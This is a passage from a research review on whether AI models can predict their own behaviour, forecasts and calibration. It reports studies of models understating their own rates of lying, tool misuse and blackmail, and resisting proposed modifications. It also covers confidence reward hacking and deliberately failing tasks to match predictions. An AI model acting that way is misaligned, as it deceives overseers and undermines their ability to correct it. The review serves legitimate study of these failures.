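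The token forecasts fit this account. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured Fable's speed at about 80 tokens per second. At that speed, a job that needs 48,000 tokens takes 10 minutes, ignoring any time spent waiting for tools. If a model forecast 36,000 tokens and 30 minutes for that job, it would underestimate the tokens by a quarter but overestimate the time threefold, because its forecasts imply a speed of only 20 tokens per second. Asking the same model for both forecasts on the same tasks would show whether it misjudges its speed.

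Researchers could then tell the model its true speed. If its time forecasts became accurate, or slightly too short because of the low token estimates, the main problem would be that the model hadn't known its speed. If they stayed far too long, human durations would have a stronger influence than the combined account suggests. Garikaparthi tried a simpler version by telling GPT-5 how much it had overestimated the time for one task. Its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times, but the later tasks were different, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

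## How well AI models predict their own behaviour

Knowing whether it will succeed at a task is different, for an AI model, from knowing how it would behave, for example whether it would stick to a correct answer when a user insisted it was wrong. The most thorough test so far suggests that models answer questions about their own behaviour mostly from general knowledge of AI assistants. They also describe themselves more favourably than they describe AI in general.

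### Predicting one's own answers

Many later studies start from *Looking Inward*, an experiment that Binder, Chua and colleagues published in 2024. It compared two models, M1 and M2:

1. The researchers recorded how M1 answered a large number of prompts.
2. They finetuned M1 to predict properties of its answers, such as the second word, without writing the answers out.
3. They finetuned M2 on the same record of M1's behaviour.
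4. They asked both models to predict M1's answers to new prompts.

In tests with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, M1 predicted its own behaviour better than M2 predicted M1's. M1 still did well after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. They concluded that it had privileged self-knowledge, meaning knowledge that an outside observer with the same information lacks. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones and on tasks unlike those in the training data.

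A model could pass this test by partly working out its answer. For example, a person who is asked for the last letter of their answer to "What is the capital of France?" thinks of Paris and says "s". M2 can't work out M1's answer this way, so M1 has a real advantage, but M1 learns little from it about how it tends to behave.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), accepts that models have an advantage in predicting themselves, because each has access to the concepts it has learned. He doesn't think this advantage shows that a model is aware of how it processes information. He also cites an experiment by Laine and colleagues in which models predicted which of two equally suitable rules they would follow, and all did only slightly better than chance.

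### Introspection or a good guess

The strongest evidence that models can introspect comes from *concept injection*. Each concept in a language model corresponds roughly to a pattern of numbers. Researchers add one of these patterns while the model is processing unrelated text, then ask whether it notices anything. The text contains no clue, so the model has to draw on its internal state to answer correctly. According to *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026), large models can notice injected concepts, and researchers can find hidden signs of detection in smaller ones.

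Song and colleagues looked for privileged self-knowledge in language models in 2025 and did not find it, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A model assigns a probability to every sentence, and it can also classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. If it had special access to its own probabilities, its classifications should match them better than they match another model's. The study found no such difference.

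*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) attributes most of the apparent advantage in Song's experiment to similarity between models. Suppose a model's judgments match its own probabilities 80 per cent of the time, a closely related model's 79 per cent of the time, and a very different model's 65 per cent of the time. At most one percentage point of the 15-point gap between the first and last figures can then come from privileged self-knowledge.

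A similar problem arises when a model estimates its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. A model can infer a high temperature from its own rambling sentence, but any reader could make the same inference. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes comparing the model's estimate with that of another model given the same prompt and sentence. The first model's estimate would count as introspection only if it were more accurate than the second's.

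The evidence on privileged access is mixed, according to the survey. Results may differ partly because studies test different abilities. A person can notice that they are annoyed without knowing how often they get annoyed in a typical week, and predicting behaviour usually requires the second kind of knowledge.

### Nine tests of behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know how their behaviour varies between situations. They used nine evaluations. Seven covered demographic discrimination, factual knowledge, giving in to a user, gaming a graded exam, misusing tools, lying under pressure, and blackmail and similar misconduct. The other two measured how an airline's customer service agent handled requests forbidden by the airline's policy.

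The method was roughly the same each time:

1. Divide the evaluation into conditions. In the test of giving in to users, or sycophancy, each condition was a subject from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.
2. Measure the model's behaviour in each condition. For sycophancy, this was how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user insisted on a wrong one.
3. Ask the model to predict the rate in each condition.
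4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with behaviour, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Correlation doesn't measure whether the predictions are too high or too low. If a model gives in 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the time in three subjects and predicts 5, 15 and 25 per cent, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is half the true rate. Blandfort and Pawar gave a model a score of zero if it made the same prediction for every condition.

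The study covered twelve model entries. Six were small to mid-sized models, and the other six came from three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each tested once with reasoning switched off and once at low effort. The table shows average correlations with the tested model's behaviour.

| Source of the prediction | Information given | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 |
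| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Another model, acting as an outside analyst | The tested model's rates in other conditions | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | Exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | Exact test items | +0.35 |
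| Other models' measured behaviour (averaged) | None | +0.53 |

Models given only a description could hardly predict their own behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to the user 0 per cent of the time in every subject. Seeing the exact test items raised the average to +0.24, but comparison with the rows below weakens the case that this shows modest self-knowledge.

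### What the controls rule out

The comparisons matter because much of the variation in behaviour is common to all models. If most assistants give in more often on questions about law than on questions about history, a model can use that pattern to predict its own behaviour fairly well without any information about itself. When Blandfort and Pawar asked instead about "capable AI agents in general", the predictions were just as good. The correlation was 0.03 higher for the general question, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference implies that asking about the model itself would improve the correlation by at most about 0.03.

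The +0.35 for other models' answers exaggerates how badly models know themselves, because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors. A fairer comparison takes each model's answers separately. These fitted the model's own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25. If each model knew its own tendencies, we would expect a much larger difference.

A model might fail to show self-knowledge because there was little to know. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation was specific to each model:

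specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)².

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, about 56 per cent of the variation is specific to the model. This share was about 4 per cent for factual knowledge, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects, but about 97 per cent in the airline tests.

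The airline tests are therefore the best place to look for self-knowledge, and their results are a little more encouraging. When models were shown the exact test items, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at +0.11 for breaking policy and +0.22 for handing the customer to a human. For their predictions about AI agents in general, the correlations were −0.09 and +0.02. But other models' predictions about *themselves* matched a given model's behaviour about as well, at +0.24 and +0.21, so the advantage of asking about "you" doesn't seem to come from knowing which model "you" refers to. Any conclusion from these tests is also shaky, because each had only seven conditions and the model saw only the start of a long conversation.

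After accounting for other models' average behaviour, self-predictions made with the test items still had a correlation of +0.12 with behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar point out that this need not be self-knowledge, because the predictions might reflect something general about the items that other models' average behaviour doesn't.

Frontier models were not clearly better than smaller models at identifying their own tendencies. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, their predictions from the exact items averaged +0.36, against +0.32 for the smaller models. The general question worked just as well for them. Their predictions also fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as they fitted their own. The comparison can't rule out some improvement, because the confidence interval for the difference in plain self-reports runs from −0.12 to +0.17. Several frontier models also never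 misbehaved in some of the agent tests, which left no variation to predict.

By contrast, Blandfort and Pawar note that the ability to detect injected concepts does seem to grow with capability. They hypothesise that a model may be able to report what it is about to say in reply to one prompt because that information is present in its internal activity as it processes the prompt. How often a model behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations, they suggest, exists only as a tendency in its parameters, and no single computation contains it. They propose testing this by searching an open model's internal activity for information about its own rates.

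They attribute what models say about themselves to pretraining, which includes a lot of text about how AI assistants behave, and to the fact that nothing in training rewards a model for tracking its own behaviour. People may describe themselves in a similar way. In a review of experiments, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported that participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that weren't the real causes. They argued that people often rely on general theories about why anyone would make such a choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* draws the same parallel with LLMs, which use hints planted in a prompt but usually don't mention them in their written reasoning.

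### Self-flattery

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted better results than they did for AI agents in general. In six of the evaluations, a high rate meant harmful behaviour, such as lying or misusing tools. On these, models put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general when given only a description of the situation, and 9 points lower when shown the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves higher scores.

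A model that rates itself above the average AI agent may be right, but the models also understated how badly they behaved. Their self-reports based on a description were lower than the measured rates by 19 points on average, and by 42 points in the tool misuse test. Asking the models about AI in general instead of themselves removed most of this error. Blandfort and Pawar had predicted that self-reports would be too low, but they added the comparison between the two questions after seeing the test results, so that comparison needs replication.

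Epley and Dunning found a similar pattern in students, who seemed to predict their own generosity from their intentions and other people's from what people usually do. The models tended to state a policy ("I would not") and answer exactly zero when asked about themselves, but they estimated a frequency when asked about AI in general. In a separate check on the six smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar paired the answers to the same items. In 27 per cent of pairs, a model gave zero for itself and a positive figure for AI in general, while the reverse happened in only 3 per cent.

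People's and models' predictions about themselves are less alike in their causes. A student may predict that they will be generous because they want to feel generous. A model may answer "I would not" because developers trained it to reject harmful behaviour, or because its training data included assistants' descriptions of themselves. A model that says it would never lie may also be trying to give the approved answer rather than an honest forecast.

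Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models were concealing what they knew about their own behaviour, using a method from surveys of embarrassing behaviour. The model gave only the number of items on a list that it would do, without identifying which ones. The researchers then worked out the rate for the sensitive item by comparing answers for lists with and without it. The resulting predictions had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. If the models had known their true rates and concealed them out of embarrassment, this method should have produced more accurate predictions. But nobody knows whether a promise of deniability affects a language model as it does a person, and Blandfort and Pawar accept that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

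Models' predictions about themselves aren't always biased in their own favour. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), models wrote research ideas and then predicted how well their own and other models' ideas would work. They were more optimistic about their own ideas by only 0.01 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.08. The tasks were small machine-learning problems, but a general tendency to present themselves favourably should have shown up there too. A trained habit of denying misconduct would explain why the bias appears in other self-predictions but not in these.

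### Learning from its own record

If models predict their own tendencies poorly, a developer could try training them to do better. Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models on records of their own answers to questionnaires in which "yes" indicates a given trait for some questions and "no" indicates it for others. They measured how much more often a model gave the answer indicating the trait when that answer was "yes" than when it was "no". This gap varies a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI isn't enough to predict it well.

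After training, each model predicted its gap on 40 new categories of question. The researchers then measured its behaviour again, because the training might have changed it. The last column of the table gives the average change in the gap, where 0.1 is 10 percentage points. All the other figures are correlations.

| Model | Self-prediction before training | After training, compared with new behaviour | After training, compared with old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
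|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves, but learning about their behaviour also changed it. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model trained this way partly describes how it behaved before training. Their main example is Llama, whose behaviour changed most, but their correlations fit this conclusion better for Qwen. Qwen's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour than with its new behaviour, while the reverse was true for Llama. However, correlations don't show whether predictions are too high or too low, so Llama could still have been predicting its old average rate.

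This error partly resembles projection bias, because in both cases an agent's picture of itself in one state stays too close to how it is in another. But projection bias is a forecasting error, and the finetuned model doesn't forecast a change in itself. It learns a figure that was correct when the researchers recorded it, but training on that figure changes the model and makes the figure out of date.

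Repeating the process might fix the problem. Suppose a model says yes to 80 per cent of certain questions, and training it to report this lowers the true rate to 70 per cent. The researchers could measure again and train it to report 70. The report and the behaviour will soon agree if the second round lowers the rate by only two points and the third by less, but they will never agree if every round shifts the rate by ten points. Gemma's behaviour changed so little that its reports were nearly accurate after one round.

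The models also learned only a narrow skill. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the *Looking Inward* training with 30,000 examples of single answers, and Llama's accuracy at predicting such answers rose from 46 to 74 per cent. But the average correlation for its self-reports on the behavioural evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern, except that one's self-reports improved slightly. So even if M1 had privileged access to its next answer, such access doesn't seem to give a model much insight into how it generally behaves.

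*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that training improved models' predictions of how a change to the prompt would alter their own answers, but it doesn't claim that the models made these predictions by introspection.

### Foreseeing retraining

Further training can change a model's dispositions, as time changes a person's tastes. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracked the considerations, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health, that influence Olmo 3's answers to subjective questions. These shifted during post-training, sometimes in ways the developers may not have intended. For example, the model became less safe after a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

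In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can foresee some changes of this kind. They finetuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour before and after, including sycophancy and deception. A forecaster saw 100 examples from a dataset and a description of the model, then estimated the probability that the training would make one kind of behaviour significantly more common. In one version, the forecaster was the model to be trained.

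These self-forecasts had an AUROC of 0.448, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test included 426 cases, and the behaviour increased in about 22 per cent of them. If the cases were independent, random guessing would give an AUROC with a standard error of about 0.034, so the shortfall could be due to chance. The models showed no sign of special insight into how training would change them.

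Chen and colleagues warn that this may reflect the difficulty of the task, because the models forecasting themselves were weaker than the outside forecasters. Even the best outside model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.653 when asked directly. A system in which one model searched the dataset for signs of trouble and a simple statistical formula combined the results scored 0.801. The training data therefore contained clues that a forecaster could use, but the models about to be trained on that data didn't seem to use them well.

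The test provides little evidence about projection bias, because AUROC doesn't measure whether a forecaster expects too little change overall. Increases in deception or sycophancy are also not quite changes in preference.

Models can sometimes tell afterwards that they have changed. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, finetuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness were closely related to how harmful they were (rank correlation 0.79).

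The trivia models may have overestimated how much the corrective training reduced their harmfulness. Their self-rated harmfulness fell by 77 per cent, from 0.62 to 0.14, while their measured harmfulness fell by only 39 per cent, from 0.71 to 0.43. But the two scales differ, and the measured score counted only the worst of ten answers to each prompt, so it could stay high even if most answers had improved.

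These ratings needn't come from introspection, since training a model to give bad answers could make it both behave badly and describe itself as bad. Either way, a model that can describe a change afterwards may still be unable to predict it.

Models also express preferences about being modified. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) finetuned models on new descriptions of themselves, and some then rejected proposed modifications more often. But rejecting a change expresses a preference about it without predicting its effects.

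Researchers have had some success in training small models to predict how further finetuning would change their answers, including answers about everyday preferences. Because those models were trained on the task, the results don't show how well an ordinary model would do. No one appears to have published a test of whether models without this training can predict how retraining would change their preferences. We therefore don't know whether models have a counterpart to projection bias or the end-of-history illusion.

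A direct test would need three figures for each preference: the rate at which the model chooses an option before retraining, the rate it predicts for afterwards, and the actual rate afterwards. The α from the projection bias formula is then

α = (actual − predicted) / (actual − before).

Researchers could also try a quicker version based on a task in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026). A model first gives its immediate view of an ethical dilemma, then predicts what it will conclude after reasoning step by step. Comparing the immediate view and the prediction with its actual conclusion would give α without retraining.

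The test should use training data whose effect an outsider can roughly predict, such as hundreds of examples of bold choices used to train a cautious model. Otherwise, a model that predicts no change could be making the best available guess and still be marked wrong, as could people in the end-of-history surveys.

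## Whether greater capability or targeted training removes the errors

Premise 4 of the inheritance argument is that greater capability doesn't remove human errors. The premise holds up poorly for textbook questions about probability and rather better for judgments that resemble ordinary office work. Training that scores a model's stated confidence against results seems to reduce errors more than warning the model about them does, but researchers have shown this mainly for answers the model has just given, not for forecasts of its future work.

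### Larger and newer models

Human-like errors can increase before they decline as models grow. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported in 2023 that intuitive mistakes emerged in large language models, then weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Kraishan cites this finding as an early sign that later training changes a model's biases. A weak model can get a trick question wrong without falling for the trick, so a model may need some ability to make the human mistake and more to avoid it.

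In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) took 16 questions from classic experiments and asked each one 100 times. Ten were about beliefs and had a correct answer, such as how much a small sample can tell you, and six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk. The researchers tested a large model, a smaller one and an older one from each of four companies. They classed each response as rational, human-like (the mistake most people make) or other.

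The table shows how the share of each kind of response changed, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer against older models | +41 | −33 | −23 | +27 |
| Larger against smaller models | +24 | −16 | −33 | +22 |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the last. The trend in beliefs is clearest in Google's models. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. On the six preference questions, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one, and Claude 3 Opus to four.

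Bini and colleagues suggest that more data and computation help large models find the right answer where there is one, and that RLHF makes the models' preferences more like those of human raters. They didn't test either explanation.

A human-like preference isn't always an error. In the first version of one question, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same final outcomes, a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first version and gamble in the second, and so did GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro in every attempt. This is inconsistent for anyone who cares only about how much money they end up with, whatever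 their taste for risk.

Ambiguity aversion, the preference for a bet with known odds over one with unknown odds, is less clearly an error. All four of the large models showed it every time. It violates expected utility theory, but some economists defend it as reasonable caution, and no later event could prove the preference wrong. The study's standard of rationality is also narrow in places. In the $1,000 question, only the cautious choice in both versions counts as rational, although gambling both times would be just as consistent.

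The belief results have a different weakness. The questions come from famous papers, so a large model's training data may include the answers. Another experiment in the study avoids this problem by using newly generated random numbers. The models received a chart of 40 values and had to forecast the next ones. Each value equalled the previous one multiplied by a fixed number, the *persistence*, plus a random shock. If the persistence is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast for the next value is 10. A forecaster who overestimates the persistence as 0.5 will predict 25.

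People tend to overestimate persistence, and so did the smaller models. This resembles projection bias in that the forecaster expects the future to be too much like the present. The larger models were nearly right about the next value, but they too overestimated persistence when forecasting five steps ahead. Mistakes about persistence matter more at that distance. For example, if the true persistence is 0.6, a value of 50 should shrink to about 4 after five steps, but a forecaster who perceives 0.8 will expect about 16.

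Telling the large models the exact formula made their short forecasts more human-like, although telling people had no effect. So greater scale removed the bias in the simplest version of the task but not in two slightly different versions.

The researchers also showed models charts of share prices and asked how much they would invest. Of the three large models, only Claude clearly invested more in shares with eye-catching gains, as people do. Both Gemini models invested less in them, though the larger one did so to a lesser extent. The researchers report that larger models responded more like people to such gains, but the estimates support a weaker claim.

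All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones don't seem to have continued the trend in preferences. In Kraishan's tests of seven models from 2025 or later, loss aversion averaged −0.59, meaning that the models tended towards the opposite of the human pattern. This finding is less certain than the reversal of the framing effect in the same study, because results varied widely across the five scenarios tested and the confidence interval runs from −0.91 to +0.03. Kraishan suggests that models trained to give "rational" answers may have learned to maximise expected value. If so, the influence that Bini and colleagues attribute to RLHF has either weakened or changed direction.

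A model's result on a textbook anchoring question may not apply elsewhere. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed the anchoring question from a 1974 paper every time, but all the newer models Kraishan tested showed anchoring in business scenarios. A model may recognise the famous question and still be influenced by an irrelevant number in a budget.

Size and capability can also have opposite effects. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how 18 models and people answered social surveys. The models tended to give kinder and more socially acceptable answers than people did, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. But models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam, answered slightly more like people. Capability explained only a small part of the differences. Size and capability can have opposite effects because a recent small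 model can be more capable than an old large one.

In that study, a model counts as biased when its answers differ from people's, whereas in the study by Bini and colleagues, it can count as biased when they match. When a question has no correct answer, whether a bias is growing or shrinking depends on the standard researchers choose.

Forecasts of one's own success have a correct answer, so we might expect them to improve along with other beliefs. One of the ten belief questions tests for overestimation of one's own performance, and three of the four large models gave the rational answer every time. But a single question asked 100 times is much weaker evidence than Barkan's 1,140 programming tasks, on which every model was overconfident.

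### Thinking for longer

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. If human biases come from quick, intuitive judgment, as many psychologists believe, these models should be less biased. Kraishan compared reasoning models from four companies with similar models that answered immediately, or with the same model with reasoning turned off, measuring the size of the bias in either direction. The reasoning models showed slightly more bias in all four families, by an average of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The confidence interval runs from −0.010 to 0.074, so the difference could be chance, but a large benefit from reasoning is unlikely.

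The experiment tested a narrower range of thinking lengths than Kraishan intended. He asked for limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting because the service he used converted all three to the same effort level. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model did not follow the limits and often exceeded the lowest one. An agent that works on a problem for an hour may behave differently from a model that thinks for a few hundred tokens.

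Reasoning reduces some biases. It lowered the benevolence bias in all three models where researchers switched it on. According to Kraishan, *The Bias is in the Details* found that two reasoning models resisted framing better than other models but showed no comparable gain on other biases.

### How sure models are of their answers

In the best-known result on calibration, mentioned earlier, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was better calibrated before its later training than after it. OpenAI measured the probabilities the model assigned to the options in a multiple-choice test, whereas many later studies ask a model to write its confidence as a number. A base model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Pretraining rewards it for assigning accurate probabilities to the next token, but when asked for its confidence, it may just write the sort of number people write.

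*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's written confidence before and after the kind of reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They had removed at least one needed paragraph from two thirds of the questions. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one.

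Before training, the model got 39.7 per cent of the questions right, and its expected calibration error was 0.53, which implies that its average stated confidence was about 93 per cent. After training, it got 63.0 per cent right and the error fell to 0.37, which is exactly the error of a model that always claims to be certain and is right 63 per cent of the time. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Training had apparently raised both its accuracy and its stated confidence, the latter to 100 per cent on every answer.

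The same thing happened on six sets of questions that the model hadn't trained on, where accuracy barely changed, at about 54 per cent, while the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Kalai and colleagues' grading argument predicts something like this, because the reward did not encourage the model to express doubt.

Evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is mixed. Damani and colleagues cite Mei and colleagues, who found that reasoning models are overconfident and can become more so as they reason more deeply, but can also improve their calibration by examining their own reasoning. Damani and colleagues also cite results from AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions that have no answer. Training models to reason often made them worse at this test.

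### Predicting events and predicting oneself

AI systems have recently become very good at forecasting world events. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that people were still ahead but that AI might overtake its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals' lead over bots grew from 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 to 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025.

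On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered subjects such as the price of oil and the spread of a virus. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building the winning system.

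The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the best human forecasters, and its questions look only about four months ahead. ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with them on this test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so improving AI systems are being compared with an old result.

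In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) raises a different problem, which is that forecasters see the current prediction-market price for some ForecastBench questions and can do fairly well by copying it. By August, none of the 527 forecasters tested had beaten the market price after a correction for the number of tests, and 442 had done worse. Without the correction, about 26 of the 527 tests would look significant by luck alone at the usual 5 per cent level. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't beat the price either, so a tie between people and AI on these questions might partly reflect the information that both received.

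Even so, these systems are much better at forecasting elections and oil prices than the models in earlier sections were at forecasting themselves. This is probably partly because a forecasting system can read the news, look up how often similar events have happened and check a market price. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes this research as AI's main advantage over people. An AI system can base nearly every part of a forecast on past cases, where people have to rely on judgment. A new model predicting its own behavior has few past cases to consult.

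Many forecasts about oneself are also conditional, such as whether one will give in if a user insists, or how one would behave after retraining. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had, roughly a year earlier, tested AI systems on conditional questions about world events and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

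This comparison between forecasting events and predicting oneself uses different systems on different tasks, so it can't show how much the two skills differ within one system. An easy test would be to ask each bot in the next Metaculus Cup to predict its own score and its rivals' scores. If a bot forecast events well and overrated only itself, a general weakness at forecasting couldn't explain the error.

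### Rewarding honest probabilities

A developer can train a model to report accurate probabilities by choosing the right score. Squared error, which trained AlphaZero to forecast its own results, is one such score. If a model has a chance *p* of being right and reports *q*, the formula for its average squared error simplifies to

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first part is uncertainty that no report can remove. The second is the extra penalty for reporting anything other than *p*. If the true chance is 0.6, for example, reporting 0.9 adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the average penalty. Statisticians call a score *proper* if honest reporting gives the best average result.

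Some scores that look sensible are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the result, an honest report of 0.6 would receive an average penalty of 0.48, while a report of 1 would receive only 0.40. A model trained on that score would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

Rewarding calibration alone creates a different problem. A model could deliberately answer every question wrongly, report zero confidence and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues therefore give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. The average reward for an honest model is then

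*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

This rises with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

Other proper scores don't always combine with accuracy in this way. The logarithmic score also rewards honesty, but its penalties have no upper limit. With 1 point for a correct answer, a model that is 50 per cent sure and reports that confidence would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could earn zero by giving an obviously wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns reward in a way the developer didn't intend. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports confidence reward hacking on practical datasets.

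Damani and colleagues trained the same small model with their combined reward and compared it with the version trained only to be correct. They also trained a separate classifier to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. Lower calibration error is better, and the new tasks are the six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
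|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the questions it trained on, the model lost almost no accuracy and became very well calibrated. Compared with training for correctness alone, the combined reward cut calibration error by 0.34 on HotpotQA and by 0.25 on new tasks, so about three quarters of the gain carried over. AUROC also rose, which is encouraging because a model could reduce its calibration error by lowering all its confidence scores equally, without those scores separating right answers from wrong ones any better.

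An error of 0.21 is still large. When the researchers collected several contradictory answers to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in them often added up to more than 100 per cent. It had learned a good deal about how reliable it was on one kind of question, but less about how reliable it was on others. A second experiment, on mathematics problems, gave similar results. The combined reward cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects.

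Most of the benefit evidently came from the reward, not from the instruction to discuss uncertainty before giving a number. When the researchers left out the discussion, the trained model's error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they gave the same instruction to the model trained for correctness, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The classifier allows a rough comparison between a model's judgment of its own answers and an outsider's. On new tasks after HotpotQA training, the model's judgment was better (0.68 against 0.58). But on mathematics, the classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). The two judged different sets of answers, so this is at best weak evidence of privileged self-knowledge.

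Researchers continue to vary the method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning. Companies that build forecasting systems learn from past events. According to Hindustan Times, they can give a system only the information available on some past date, see what it predicts, change its instructions and run it again. People can't repeat a forecast this way because they can't forget what happened. But information about the result can leak into the test, which is the reason *AI forecasting in 2026* gives for distrusting many claims based on past questions.

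The models in these experiments judged answers or forecast events unrelated to their own later conduct. Applying the method to self-prediction looks straightforward for success, cost and time. The model would forecast all three before each task, and its reward would depend partly on how close it came. Scoring by squared error makes the average the best forecast. In the earlier example of a task whose token use varied between runs, a model trained this way would learn to forecast the average of 25,000 tokens rather than the most common figure of 10,000.

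Training would also change the model's success rate, so its forecasts would have to change too. Damani and colleagues think this may be an advantage. Their model's accuracy rose throughout training, and they suggest that repeatedly adjusting its confidence made its forecasting more robust. By contrast, when Blandfort and Pawar finetuned models on a fixed record, the resulting forecasts partly described the models as they were before finetuning.

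A model that forecasts its own performance could also cheat by predicting failure and then failing on purpose. The combined reward discourages this, because predicting failure and then failing earns zero, while an honest attempt with a 60 per cent chance of success earns 0.36 on average.

### Warnings and instructions

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to avoid the bias. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, as judges of other models' answers. For one of the six biases it studied, the tendency to prefer an answer because it came first, the instruction was to answer "while being aware of order bias". The paper reports that such reminders reduced the effect of all six biases.

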